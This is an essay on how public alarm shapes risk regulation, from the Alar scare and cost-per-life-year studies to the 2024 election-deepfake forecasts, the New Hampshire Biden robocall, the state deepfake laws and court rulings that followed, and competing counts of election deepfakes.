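The Alar scare of 1989 affected apple sales before it affected regulation. Growers sprayed Alar, the trade name for daminozide, on apple trees to stop the fruit dropping early. On 26 February 1989, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, of children's cancer risk from pesticide residues, which singled out Alar. Several school systems stopped serving apples, and apple sales fell sharply. In June the manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States. The EPA, which had already begun moving towards a ban, ended the remaining food uses later that year.

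Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, discuss Alar and Love Canal as cases of probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. In one of their experiments, people who read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water said they would pay no more to remove the risk when it was ten times larger. In another, people demanded about the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one.

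Defenders of the alarm over Alar have a fair case. The EPA had decided to act before the broadcast because a breakdown product of Alar caused tumours in mice, and it continued to class that product as a probable human carcinogen. Apple growers in Washington State sued CBS over their losses and failed because they could not show that the broadcast was false. Two years before the broadcast, the EPA's experts had also placed pesticide residues among the gravest problems, while the public ranked them seventh, so the scare moved opinion towards the expert view. But the experts' ranking covered every pesticide on every food, and the EPA's estimate of the risk from Alar was several times lower than the campaigners'. Alar was probably a real but small hazard that its critics described as a large one.

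### The cost of a saved year of life

If fear steers regulation, we would expect some rules to cost far more than others for the same benefit. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures and converted them to dollars per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against fatal injury, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances, almost 150 times the medical figure.

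Controlling radioactive emissions at plants that refine phosphorus costs $2.8 million a year, according to Tengs's summary for general readers, published by the think tank NCPA. The controls save at most one life per decade, so each life saved costs at least $28 million. The reported cost per year of life saved is $5.4 million, which implies that each person saved gains only about five years.

In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, calculated that the same money, spent where it did most good, would save 60,200 more lives a year. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder", and opponents of regulation often cited the figure. *Unfinished Business* also became what LSU Law Center calls a "cudgel" in the campaign to require cost-benefit analysis for every environmental protection.

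Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, went back to the underlying studies and found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study had never taken effect. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the larger study were toxin controls that no agency had adopted. Nobody had even proposed a rule for the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills estimated to cost $99 billion per year of life saved. Heinzerling, a law professor, had taken a side in the dispute by testifying against Graham's appointment to the White House office that reviews federal rules, but the objections are specific enough to check. Tengs replied that the team had assumed no implementation for 20 of the 185 measures, and that according to its experts, firms might carry out some controls without a rule. Heinzerling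 found it implausible that companies would volunteer for such expensive measures, and that is surely right, so dropping measures that were never adopted would not free any money for vaccinations.

The list also counted some measures more than once. Controlling arsenic at glass plants appeared twice, with estimates of $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life. The method ignored nonfatal illnesses, damage to ecosystems and unquantified benefits. It also discounted future years of life by 5 percent annually, so a year lived 42 years from now counted as an eighth of a year. Because cancer often appears decades after exposure, this discounting weighs heavily against toxin controls.

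Discounting cannot explain the whole gap, since a 30-year delay at 5 percent shrinks a benefit only about fourfold, far short of 150. The unadopted measures matter more, and they weaken the popular reading of the study. If the EPA rejected most of the least cost-effective measures, often because the costs exceeded the benefits, then its officials were resisting fear at least some of the time. Over half of the lives in the famous total would be saved by reallocating medical spending, and less than 2 percent by reallocating money within the EPA. Tengs protested that the papers were "simply not focussed on the EPA".

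### A neglected gas and some warnings that were right

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from soil and rock. The EPA, which was used to dealing with man-made pollution, acknowledged that radon was an awkward subject (EPA, 1986). The GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported that radon raises the risk of lung cancer and that the EPA knew of no safe level. The EPA now attributes about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to radon, most of them among smokers. The main federal radon law, passed in 1988, set a national goal for cleaner indoor air and funded advice and state programmes, but it did not require homeowners to test or repair anything.

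Allen suggested that people shrug off indoor air pollution because its sources are familiar and they can't find a scapegoat. This fits radon especially well, since no company put it there. Measured harm doesn't easily explain why people reacted more strongly to Love Canal, but part of the difference may be reasonable. Homeowners can fix a radon problem on their own, but they can't clean up a chemical dump next door.

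Leaded petrol shows what can happen when officials wait for proof. After refinery workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, some doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study, and companies went on selling leaded petrol for another half-century. The Clean Air Act of 1970 did not let the EPA give lead priority over smog, which The Wilson Quarterly (1987) describes as much less dangerous. Late in 1973, according to SourceWatch, the agency published a study finding that lead from exhausts directly threatened health, and then issued rules to reduce it gradually, while industry still disputed the harm. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980 as the amount of lead in petrol dropped, which supported the agency's decision.

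Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, was another alarm that officials played down. The British government assured the public that the disease could not pass from cattle to people, while newspapers insisted that it might. Ministers eventually had to admit that it probably had. Rooke (2020), in *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, analysed 63,423 articles and interviewed 20 journalists. The journalists said the admission had vindicated their campaigning, and newspapers then went through a sceptical phase, openly challenging official assurances about other technologies. Coverage of risk rose from 803 articles in 1995 to 2,654 in 2004. Some later campaigns concerned mobile phone masts and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, where the official assurances were sound. A false reassurance can therefore do lasting damage by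 giving people good reason to doubt later assurances that are true.

### What AI regulators cannot borrow

Legislatures respond to fears about AI much as they did to these earlier scares. Legislators hear from worried constituents, pass a law addressing the worry and seldom ask what else the effort might have achieved. The consequences may be milder for election deepfakes, because Superfund committed the government to years of expensive work, while most state deepfake laws require labels or impose penalties and need little public money. If such a law is misdirected, the main harm is likely to be to speech.

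The measurements used for earlier risks do not carry over to most AI harms. Toxicologists can give rats a known dose and count tumours, and epidemiologists can compare exposed people with their neighbours. Even with a list of residents, a state cancer registry and a similar population in the surrounding county, the researchers at Love Canal could not say whether the landfill had caused a few extra cancers. Nobody keeps a register of voters who have seen a deepfake, and a blood test cannot show how much it changed their trust in an election. Comparative risk assessment, the ranking of different hazards on a common scale, relied heavily on judgement even in 1987, when cancer was the best-understood risk and Morgenstern still called the data weak. For most AI harms, experts would have little besides judgement to rely on.

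Chemicals also stay the same, so a 1980 finding about benzene was still true in 1990. Image generators change, and a study of the 2024 versions may be of little use for judging those of 2026, whether its results were reassuring or alarming.

Ozone regulation may be a better precedent for people who want law to anticipate harm from AI. Before the 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that destroy ozone, scientists from several countries worked towards a shared estimate of how much ozone would disappear. EPA staff then built a numerical model that projected the damage extra ultraviolet light would do to health and ecosystems, and American negotiators used it. The treaty came before most of the harm, but its supporters had written down how much harm they expected and why, so others could check their reasoning. Few of the people who warned about deepfakes in 2024 had done this.

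## The 2024 forecasts about election deepfakes and the laws that followed

The best-known warnings about election deepfakes included no written estimate of the expected damage. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change the course of voters' preferences. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) quotes this and other examples, including an April 2024 Washington Post warning that deepfakes threatened to upend elections around the world and that "No one can stop them". The Associated Press reported that AI could disrupt the European elections. Many of these warnings said only that something could happen, so elections without disruption cannot refute them. The World Economic Forum's ranking is no easier to check, because it scored how severe a risk would be without naming a specific event.

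Still, the warnings imply testable predictions. If AI was about to swamp elections, fact-checkers should have dealt mostly with AI-made fakes. If fakes were going to keep people from voting, false voting instructions should have circulated widely enough to alter turnout. If foreign governments stood to gain, their operations should have come to depend on AI. A month after the US vote, Tuquero (2024) reviewed the campaign in *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and found that viral falsehoods had relied mainly on older techniques, such as text posts and images taken out of context. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University and helped build a database of political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that there had been no massive last-minute campaign to mislead voters about polling places.

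By election day, US intelligence officials had become more cautious than the press in their claims about AI. Researchers had warned in 2023 that AI would let foreign adversaries run influence operations faster and more cheaply. In September 2024 the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the federal body that assesses such operations, said that AI had not "revolutionized" them. It said that to threaten the election with AI, a foreign government would have to get round the restrictions built into AI tools, avoid detection, and choose its targets and spread the material well. This list was easier to check than Jourová's metaphor because it named the steps at which a plot could fail. In the operations the agencies flagged, actors were more common than AI. In one video, which analysts traced to a Russian network, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash.

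Some researchers had disagreed with the warnings from the start. In October 2023, Simon, Altay and cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people who want misinformation already have plenty, that its producers could already make convincing material without AI, and that personalizing messages does little to make them more persuasive. Their article was available before legislators voted on most of the state laws, and the 2024 elections went much as it implied.

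### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message dismissed Republican efforts to recruit Democrats as "a bunch of malarkey" and told listeners to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections.

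The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts and interviews. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script himself and chose "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician. The magician made the audio with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions by 10:13. He later said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, as Tuquero reports. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

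Kramer chose the caller ID as carefully as the voice. He wanted a local number, because people are more likely to answer one, and he wanted it to be connected with the campaign urging Democrats to write in Biden's name, which was not on the ballot. In public campaign finance records he found the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who helped run the write-in effort, as Fortune (2024) reported. Her phone started ringing at about 6:17 that evening. By eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from strangers, and she left a restaurant to spend that night and the next day correcting the message.

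Kramer first asked a calling company for about 25,000 calls, and Calvet-Bademunt gives a total of up to 20,000 voters. The company's records show 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. The number of calls does not show how many votes were lost, if any, and Biden won the primary on write-in votes. The fine did not depend on anyone having stayed home, because the federal law on caller ID punishes intent to defraud whether or not the fraud succeeds.

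On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered voices made with AI. The ruling interpreted a decades-old statute, though news reports described it as a ban on AI voices in robocalls. The commission had begun looking into AI and robocalls in 2023, but it still ruled unusually quickly, probably partly because of the calls.

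In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The fine was for faking a caller ID, an offence under a 2009 law, so Kramer would have been just as liable if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the network, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. Lingo had earlier said that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules.

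New Hampshire also brought 26 criminal charges against Kramer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*. Tuquero counted 13 felonies among them. The felonies were for voter suppression and the lesser charges for impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025. His defence had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, so the acquittal shows little about how a jury would treat a deepfake in an election whose status nobody disputed.

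Kramer said he had acted to bring about tighter rules, and compared himself to someone who smuggles an object through airport security to expose its flaws. His behaviour at the time does not fit this explanation well. On the morning after the calls he sent the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". He admitted responsibility only after the magician had gone public, more than a month after the calls.

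The robocall confirmed part of the forecasts. One man with a laptop could imitate a president well enough to confuse voters, for a few dollars, but the case did not show that such calls would become common. Tuquero notes that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

### What the laws require

Legislators have mainly written disclosure laws, which allow campaigns to use AI-made or AI-altered material if it carries a label, and prohibitions, which make distributing the material unlawful even with a label. One California disclosure law, AB 2355, requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Of the first 20 states to legislate, 18 chose disclosure, while Texas and Minnesota chose prohibition, according to the R Street Institute. Many disclosure laws are worded as bans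 with an exception for labelled material, so some counts of "bans" are higher than others.

Hawaii's 2024 deepfake law covered advertisements that were made with certain digital technologies, depicted a person saying or doing something they did not say or do, and would lead a reasonable viewer to believe the depiction. The "reasonable viewer" condition is meant to exclude obvious jokes. California's lawyers used a looser definition in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the lawsuit over that state's laws. They described a deepfake as manipulated media in which someone digitally creates a person's likeness or voice, or swaps it with another person's. That description would cover a candidate's authorised clone of his own voice.

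Many laws also set conditions on intent and timing. The table compares six.

| Law | Main rule | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (2023) | No campaigning with realistic deepfakes, labelled or not; labels required at other times | 90 days before an election | In force since January 2024 |
| Minnesota (2023) | A crime to share what one knows is a deepfake, with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result; a label is no defence | 90 days before an election or nominating convention | In force; courts have refused to suspend it |
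| California AB 2839 (2024) | No deceptive election material, except labelled satire | 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after | Blocked since October 2024; the state appealed |
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms must remove or label deceptive election posts | Set periods around an election | Blocked for X and Rumble |
| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | No reckless distribution of deceptive advertisements without a label | February to the general election in even years | Struck down in January 2026 |
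| Montana SB 25 (2025) | No paying for or sponsoring a deepfake of a candidate without disclosure | 60 days before voting starts | Blocked for two plaintiffs |

South Korea's National Assembly banned election deepfakes in December 2023, ahead of a general election the following April. Violators face up to seven years in prison. The law is stricter than nearly all the American ones because even labeled deepfakes are illegal in the 90 days before an election. The same rule in the United States would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and the First Amendment protects most false speech. The Assembly acted a month before the New Hampshire robocall, so the call can't have prompted the ban. The European Union's AI Act, which requires labels on AI-generated content, was also proposed before the robocall, in 2021.

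The time limits leave a lot of campaigning uncovered. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes how Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, shared unlabelled AI videos of himself and his opponents, often in comic-book scenes. State law required a label only if he intended to harm a candidate or deceive voters. Intent requirements protect satirists but make the laws hard to enforce.

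### Did the laws follow the alarm?

Public Citizen, which campaigns for election-deepfake laws, lists every state bill and its outcome. The table below uses the version updated on 21 October 2026 to count the states that passed their first such law in each year. The last column divides that count by the number of states that had never passed one when the year began.

| Year | States passing a first law | States that had never passed one | Share that acted |
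|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 2020–2022 | 0 | 48 | 0% |
| 2023 | 3 | 48 | 6% |
| 2024 | 16 | 45 | 36% |
| 2025 | 7 | 29 | 24% |
| 2026, to 21 October | 5 | 22 | 23% |

In total, 33 states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Two of these laws are no longer in force, because Massachusetts let its law expire in February 2025 after less than three months and a court struck down Hawaii's. Other counts differ slightly because their compilers disagree about which laws qualify. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 29 states by mid-2026, according to FiftyPlusOne.

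States passed election deepfake laws much faster after the robocall. Five states had passed them in the previous five years. Six more did so in March 2024 alone, and twelve had done so by the end of May. This is what we would expect if a vivid event drove the laws.

But some bills predated the robocall. Wisconsin enacted its law in March 2024, and a senator's version of the bill dated from November 2023. Legislators in Illinois, New Jersey, New York and Ohio had also introduced bills before the robocall. Several of the March laws came from sessions that opened in January, so their sponsors must have been planning them in the autumn. In New Hampshire, one deepfake bill failed in February, weeks after the calls, and legislators sent another for study in March. The state did not enact a law until July, by which time twelve others had moved ahead of it. The robocall probably helped existing bills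 to pass more than it inspired new ones. Without it, the election year and rapidly improving tools would probably still have produced a wave of laws, though perhaps a smaller one.

States also copy one another. The recurring windows of 60 or 90 days, the reasonable-viewer test and the exemption for labelled material suggest shared drafting. Idaho passed its law in March 2024, the same month as two of its neighbours, Oregon and Utah, and after a third, Washington, had acted in 2023. This is weak evidence of copying, since neighbouring states resemble each other in many ways. Copying would explain how a law spread quickly among legislators who had little evidence of their own, but it wouldn't show whether the first state had a good reason to pass it.

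Enactments slowed after the 2024 election, when the reassuring studies appeared. The number of new states fell from 16 in 2024 to seven in 2025 and five in 2026. Most of the fall in 2026 came from there being fewer states left to act, so the last column, which shows the share of remaining states that acted, is a better guide. That share dropped by about a third in 2025 and then held steady. The 2025 figure includes Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, whose legislatures hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years, so 2025 was their first chance to respond to the events of 2024. Without them, four of the 26 remaining states acted that year, or 15 percent.

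A fall of this size can be explained without the studies, because the keenest states had legislated first and those left were the ones whose legislators had hesitated. If legislators were following the evidence, it is harder to explain why the rate stayed so far above its level before the alarm. Neither 2023 nor 2025 had a general election, yet 6 percent of the available states acted in 2023, before any reassuring study, and 24 percent acted in 2025, after several had appeared. Some states passed laws only after earlier bills had failed. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and the state enacted one in June 2026. Maryland's bills failed in 2024 and 2025 before one became law in May 2026. Attempts in other states failed. Virginia's governor vetoed two bills in March 2025, and a Georgia bill that had passed both chambers died in January 2026.

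The Vermont legislature's files show some of what its members were told. In April 2025, Kuckuk (2025), a specialist at the NCSL, told them in a presentation that campaigns did not use deepfakes much "yet". He added that research was unclear on whether disclosure labels work, that their effects are small, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. The state Senate had already passed the bill in March, and the House passed it in June. In January 2026, the Senate committee received a copy of the ruling that had struck down one of California's laws. Vermont enacted its law two months later.

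Legislators had a respectable reason to go on, since the word "yet" implied that the problem could grow, and the quantity of AI advertising did grow by 2026. The California ruling also concerned a broader law than most. Still, the Vermont bill passed without anyone having to show that deepfakes were doing damage, even though an expert had advised that the problem was still small and the remedy uncertain.

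Another possible reason AI had little effect on the 2024 elections is that the laws worked. Schiff believes that detection, public awareness and outright bans all mattered. Calvet-Bademunt replies that the laws cannot explain AI's limited impact, because many states and the federal government had no relevant rules and the AI Act was not yet in effect. Calvet-Bademunt has the better argument about the laws, since a Wisconsin statute could hardly have protected voters in Pennsylvania. The argument is weaker against the idea that the companies' precautions helped, because those applied everywhere. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, though PolitiFact found that Meta's tool still readily made pictures supporting the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets.

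### What the courts made of the laws

The main legal challenge came from Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Gavin Newsom, California's governor, denounced the video and in September signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued within minutes, according to their own account of the case, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

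Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 that October and blocked it permanently in August 2025. In the first ruling, which Ballotpedia quotes, he called the risks of deepfakes significant but the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Under strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content, the state must have a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way of protecting it. California had such an interest in honest elections, but Mendez held in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) that the law went further than that interest justified, since the state could have relied on fact-checking and on answering false speech with true speech. The required labels would also defeat the purpose of the satire, a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). The state's lawyers could not say whether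 Kohls's video broke the law, which helped persuade Mendez that the law was too vague.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), the law would have made platforms remove posts that users reported. Mendez held that this conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, and he did not rule on the free-speech question. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The case did not involve AB 2355, which requires committees to label their AI advertisements. At last report the appeal was undecided, and in September 2026 California enacted another election-deepfake law, AB 502.

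The ruling against Hawaii's law dealt more directly with measured harm. Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the law in January 2026, in a suit by the satirical website Babylon Bee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Defamation and fraud, which the state may punish, typically require proof of actual harm. Hawaii's law required only that a person recklessly disregard a risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing voters' behaviour, and Park called that risk "speculative and unquantifiable". She also thought the law would leave officials to judge the risk by their own views.

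The state's expert argued that deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and that they spread too quickly for corrections to keep up. The Babylon Bee's expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. Both experts agreed that teaching people to spot fakes would help, but the state objected mainly that teaching costs more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also noted that there was no sign in the legislative record that lawmakers had considered less restrictive alternatives.

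That omission supports the claim that states passed these laws before they had enough evidence of harm. The rulings as a whole support it less than critics suggest. Under strict scrutiny, courts ask whether a state could protect elections with less damage to speech, so a law can fail even when the harm is large and well documented. Even if Hawaii's expert had produced a precise count of changed votes, the state might still have lost, because fact-checking and education would have remained available as less restrictive alternatives.

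Minnesota's law remains in force, but no court has ruled it constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it in September 2024. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because Franson had waited 16 months after its passage to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The social network X sued separately, and in July 2025 the court put its constitutional claims on hold until the appeal in Kohls and Franson's case was over (internetcases, 2025, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*). In December the court rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the law, because X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that entitled it to sue (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X's free-speech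 claim remained undecided (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photographs of candidates that it had altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator opened an investigation. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing its law against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, which left them free to run the advertisements they had planned for the general election. The law still applied to everyone else in Montana because the Supreme Court has limited how far such orders can reach, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Legislators may have had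 fake videos of last-minute confessions in mind, but the first people to test the law in court had put altered photographs on printed flyers, a kind of manipulation that predates AI.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at state AI laws in general. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California stood to lose most because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state. Many headlines said Trump had blocked the states from legislating, but Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) objected that an executive order cannot do that. Techdirt is right on the law, since only Congress or the courts can override a state statute. The order did, however, direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws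 in court.

In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed that Congress override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Unless it exempted election law, the override could suspend the deepfake laws along with rules on hiring, health care and much else, and the evidence on deepfakes would have played no part in the decision. By late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, so campaigns in the 2026 midterms faced whichever state laws the courts had left in force.

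## How many election deepfakes appeared and how far they spread

Legislators passed election-deepfake laws in 2024 before anyone could know how many deepfakes that year's campaigns would produce. By March 2025, several universities, research institutes and news organisations had compiled lists of the deepfakes. Their totals range from 11 to nearly 500, mainly because each group had its own rule about what to include.

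### The lists from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan classified half of WIRED's 78 cases as deceptive, such as those in which someone used AI to make a candidate appear to say something they hadn't said. The non-deceptive half included parodies, openly translated speeches and a chatbot's wrong answers to genuine questions. In 22 cases candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those they apparently just wanted better campaign material. Journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present news that might have exposed a human presenter to government retribution. A local news organisation in Arizona made deepfakes to show its audience how easy they are to make.

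The deceptive half of WIRED's list includes four videos that used politicians' likenesses to promote financial scams. Without them, the list contains only 35 deceptive political fakes worldwide.

Other groups used different criteria. The German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, began collecting in September 2023 and listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections worldwide. New York University's archive of AI use in US political communications has 71 examples (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025, *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*). Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database holds just under 500, because it goes back to 2017 and includes posts by ordinary users as well as campaigns.

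The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only cases that went viral. It found 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections. Its count for the United States was higher.

| List | What it covers | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED | AI-made political content in 2024 elections worldwide | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes related to 2024 elections worldwide, from September 2023 | 133 |
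| New York University | AI use in US political communications | 71 |
| Purdue University | Political deepfakes since 2017, including ordinary users' posts | Just under 500 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral cases in the UK general election | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral cases in the EU and French elections | 11 |

Sources disagree even on the total for a single list. Kapoor and Narayanan report 133 entries in the German Marshall Fund's list, while Brennen and colleagues imply that it had fewer than 100. Perhaps one paper counted only part of it. WIRED also recorded one video as AI-made when it showed a hired actor.

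The British cases were few but varied. According to Stockwell, Facebook pages linked to the Russian government posted xenophobic AI images aimed at British voters, while people in Britain made deepfakes of politicians to derail discussions. Climate campaigners used a deepfake to complain that the election debates had neglected the environment. One candidate campaigned through a chatbot called AI Steve, which took questions from the public and, with volunteers' help, turned them into policy proposals. Nobody needs protection from the last two uses, so anyone counting cases has to decide whether to include them.

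### Cheap fakes and what it costs to do without AI

Deepfake counts are hard to interpret without counts of other falsehoods. The News Literacy Project found seven cheap fakes for every AI-made item in the US election, and ratios elsewhere were higher. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. According to Tuquero, Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major 2024 elections.

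These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. A ratio of seven to one means that about one manipulated item in eight involved AI, but most falsehoods are plain text or a politician's own words, with no manipulated media. Meta's percentage has the widest denominator because it compares political AI content with fact-checked misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of election misinformation alone must have been higher. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low number. Still, four sources with different methods and motives all found AI in a minority of cases, usually a small one.

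Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that any of the deceptive fakes could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars, as two well-known cases illustrate. Donald Trump shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Anyone with Photoshop could have added an endorsement to a photograph of Swift, and a campaign could have handed out "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts at a rally. Two of the images were genuine photographs of a supporter wearing such a shirt. Because the New Hampshire robocall played the same recording to everyone, its organisers could have hired a voice impersonator.

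But AI changes more than cost. The magician in the robocall case delivered the audio in little over an hour. Kramer could probably have found a good impressionist for a similar fee, but perhaps not as quickly, and an impressionist might have asked what the recording was for. What people did is better evidence than the price estimates. The Russian network that accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run had access to AI tools and still chose to pay an actor.

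### How far the 2024 fakes travelled

The lists mostly record that a fake existed, and it is harder to establish how far each one spread. Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, co-wrote a study of political images in the 2024 presidential race that found AI-generated images went viral less than traditional memes. He told Tuquero that accounts with large followings on platforms like Instagram used AI less, which may explain part of the gap, since an image's spread depends heavily on who posts it.

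The claim usually comes before the AI images that illustrate it, as with the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, made the claim, and AI images of animal abuse then spread widely online. The images gave supporters something to share, but the claim already had a very large audience.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain this pattern through demand. People look for information that fits their worldview and are less suspicious of it, so an extra thousand fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans, who already had plenty to read. Similarly, the Turing Institute's researchers found that people consuming deepfakes in Europe often already agreed with their message. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument works best in polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can reach voters about equally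 well. Cheap production of fakes might change more in a country with one rich party and several poor ones.

The New Hampshire robocall, the most famous deepfake of the year, had a small direct audience. It went out in fewer than 10,000 calls, some of which must have gone to voicemail or ended in a quick hang-up. Far more people almost certainly learned of it from the news, which reported that it was fake.

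### What the lists miss

Even a short list of examples was hard to compile for the NYU archive. The researchers wanted to look beyond the famous fakes of national politicians and record how campaigns used AI in state and local races. They worked with the American Association of Political Consultants and expected consultants to submit their own work, but very few did, possibly because voters dislike AI in campaigns. The researchers also invited submissions from the public, but research assistants ended up finding most of the examples.

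Meta and Google both label some political ads made with AI, but the labels did not appear in the data that researchers could download. The assistants had to page through the companies' ad libraries, looking for a thin grey line with the words "digitally created". Most of what they found would not have made national news: county and state campaigns that had disclosed using digital tools, a candidate for governor who had deceptively altered images, and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model.

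Private messages are a larger gap in these lists. A fake shared in a family's group chat leaves no public trace unless somebody forwards it to a journalist. Good fakes are also less likely to be listed than bad ones, because a list can include only what somebody has recognised as fake. AI-written text is even harder to recognise. Stockwell describes people in Britain running fake bot accounts to promote their favourite party, and a researcher could not easily tell how many of the accounts' posts a language model wrote.

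In principle, one can use the overlap between lists of deepfakes to estimate how many nobody has listed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. If two groups each list 70 fakes and 35 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 70 × 70 ÷ 35, or 140. If only seven appear on both, the estimate is 700. The method assumes that the two groups searched independently, and here they did not. Many of the NYU examples had already been in the national news, where other list-makers also looked, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

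Brennen and colleagues conclude that there are too few data to say what AI did to the 2024 election. They had criticised the alarm beforehand, and they agree that the worst predictions did not come true. However, they object to the confident verdicts that followed, and they call several claims "impetuous", including the one in Kapoor and Narayanan's title, that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Zeve Sanderson, one of the three, had told Michigan Public (2024) in December that it "wasn't quite the year of AI elections like many folks foretold". His remark is consistent with their conclusion, because one can report seeing no surge of AI content without claiming to have measured how much there was.

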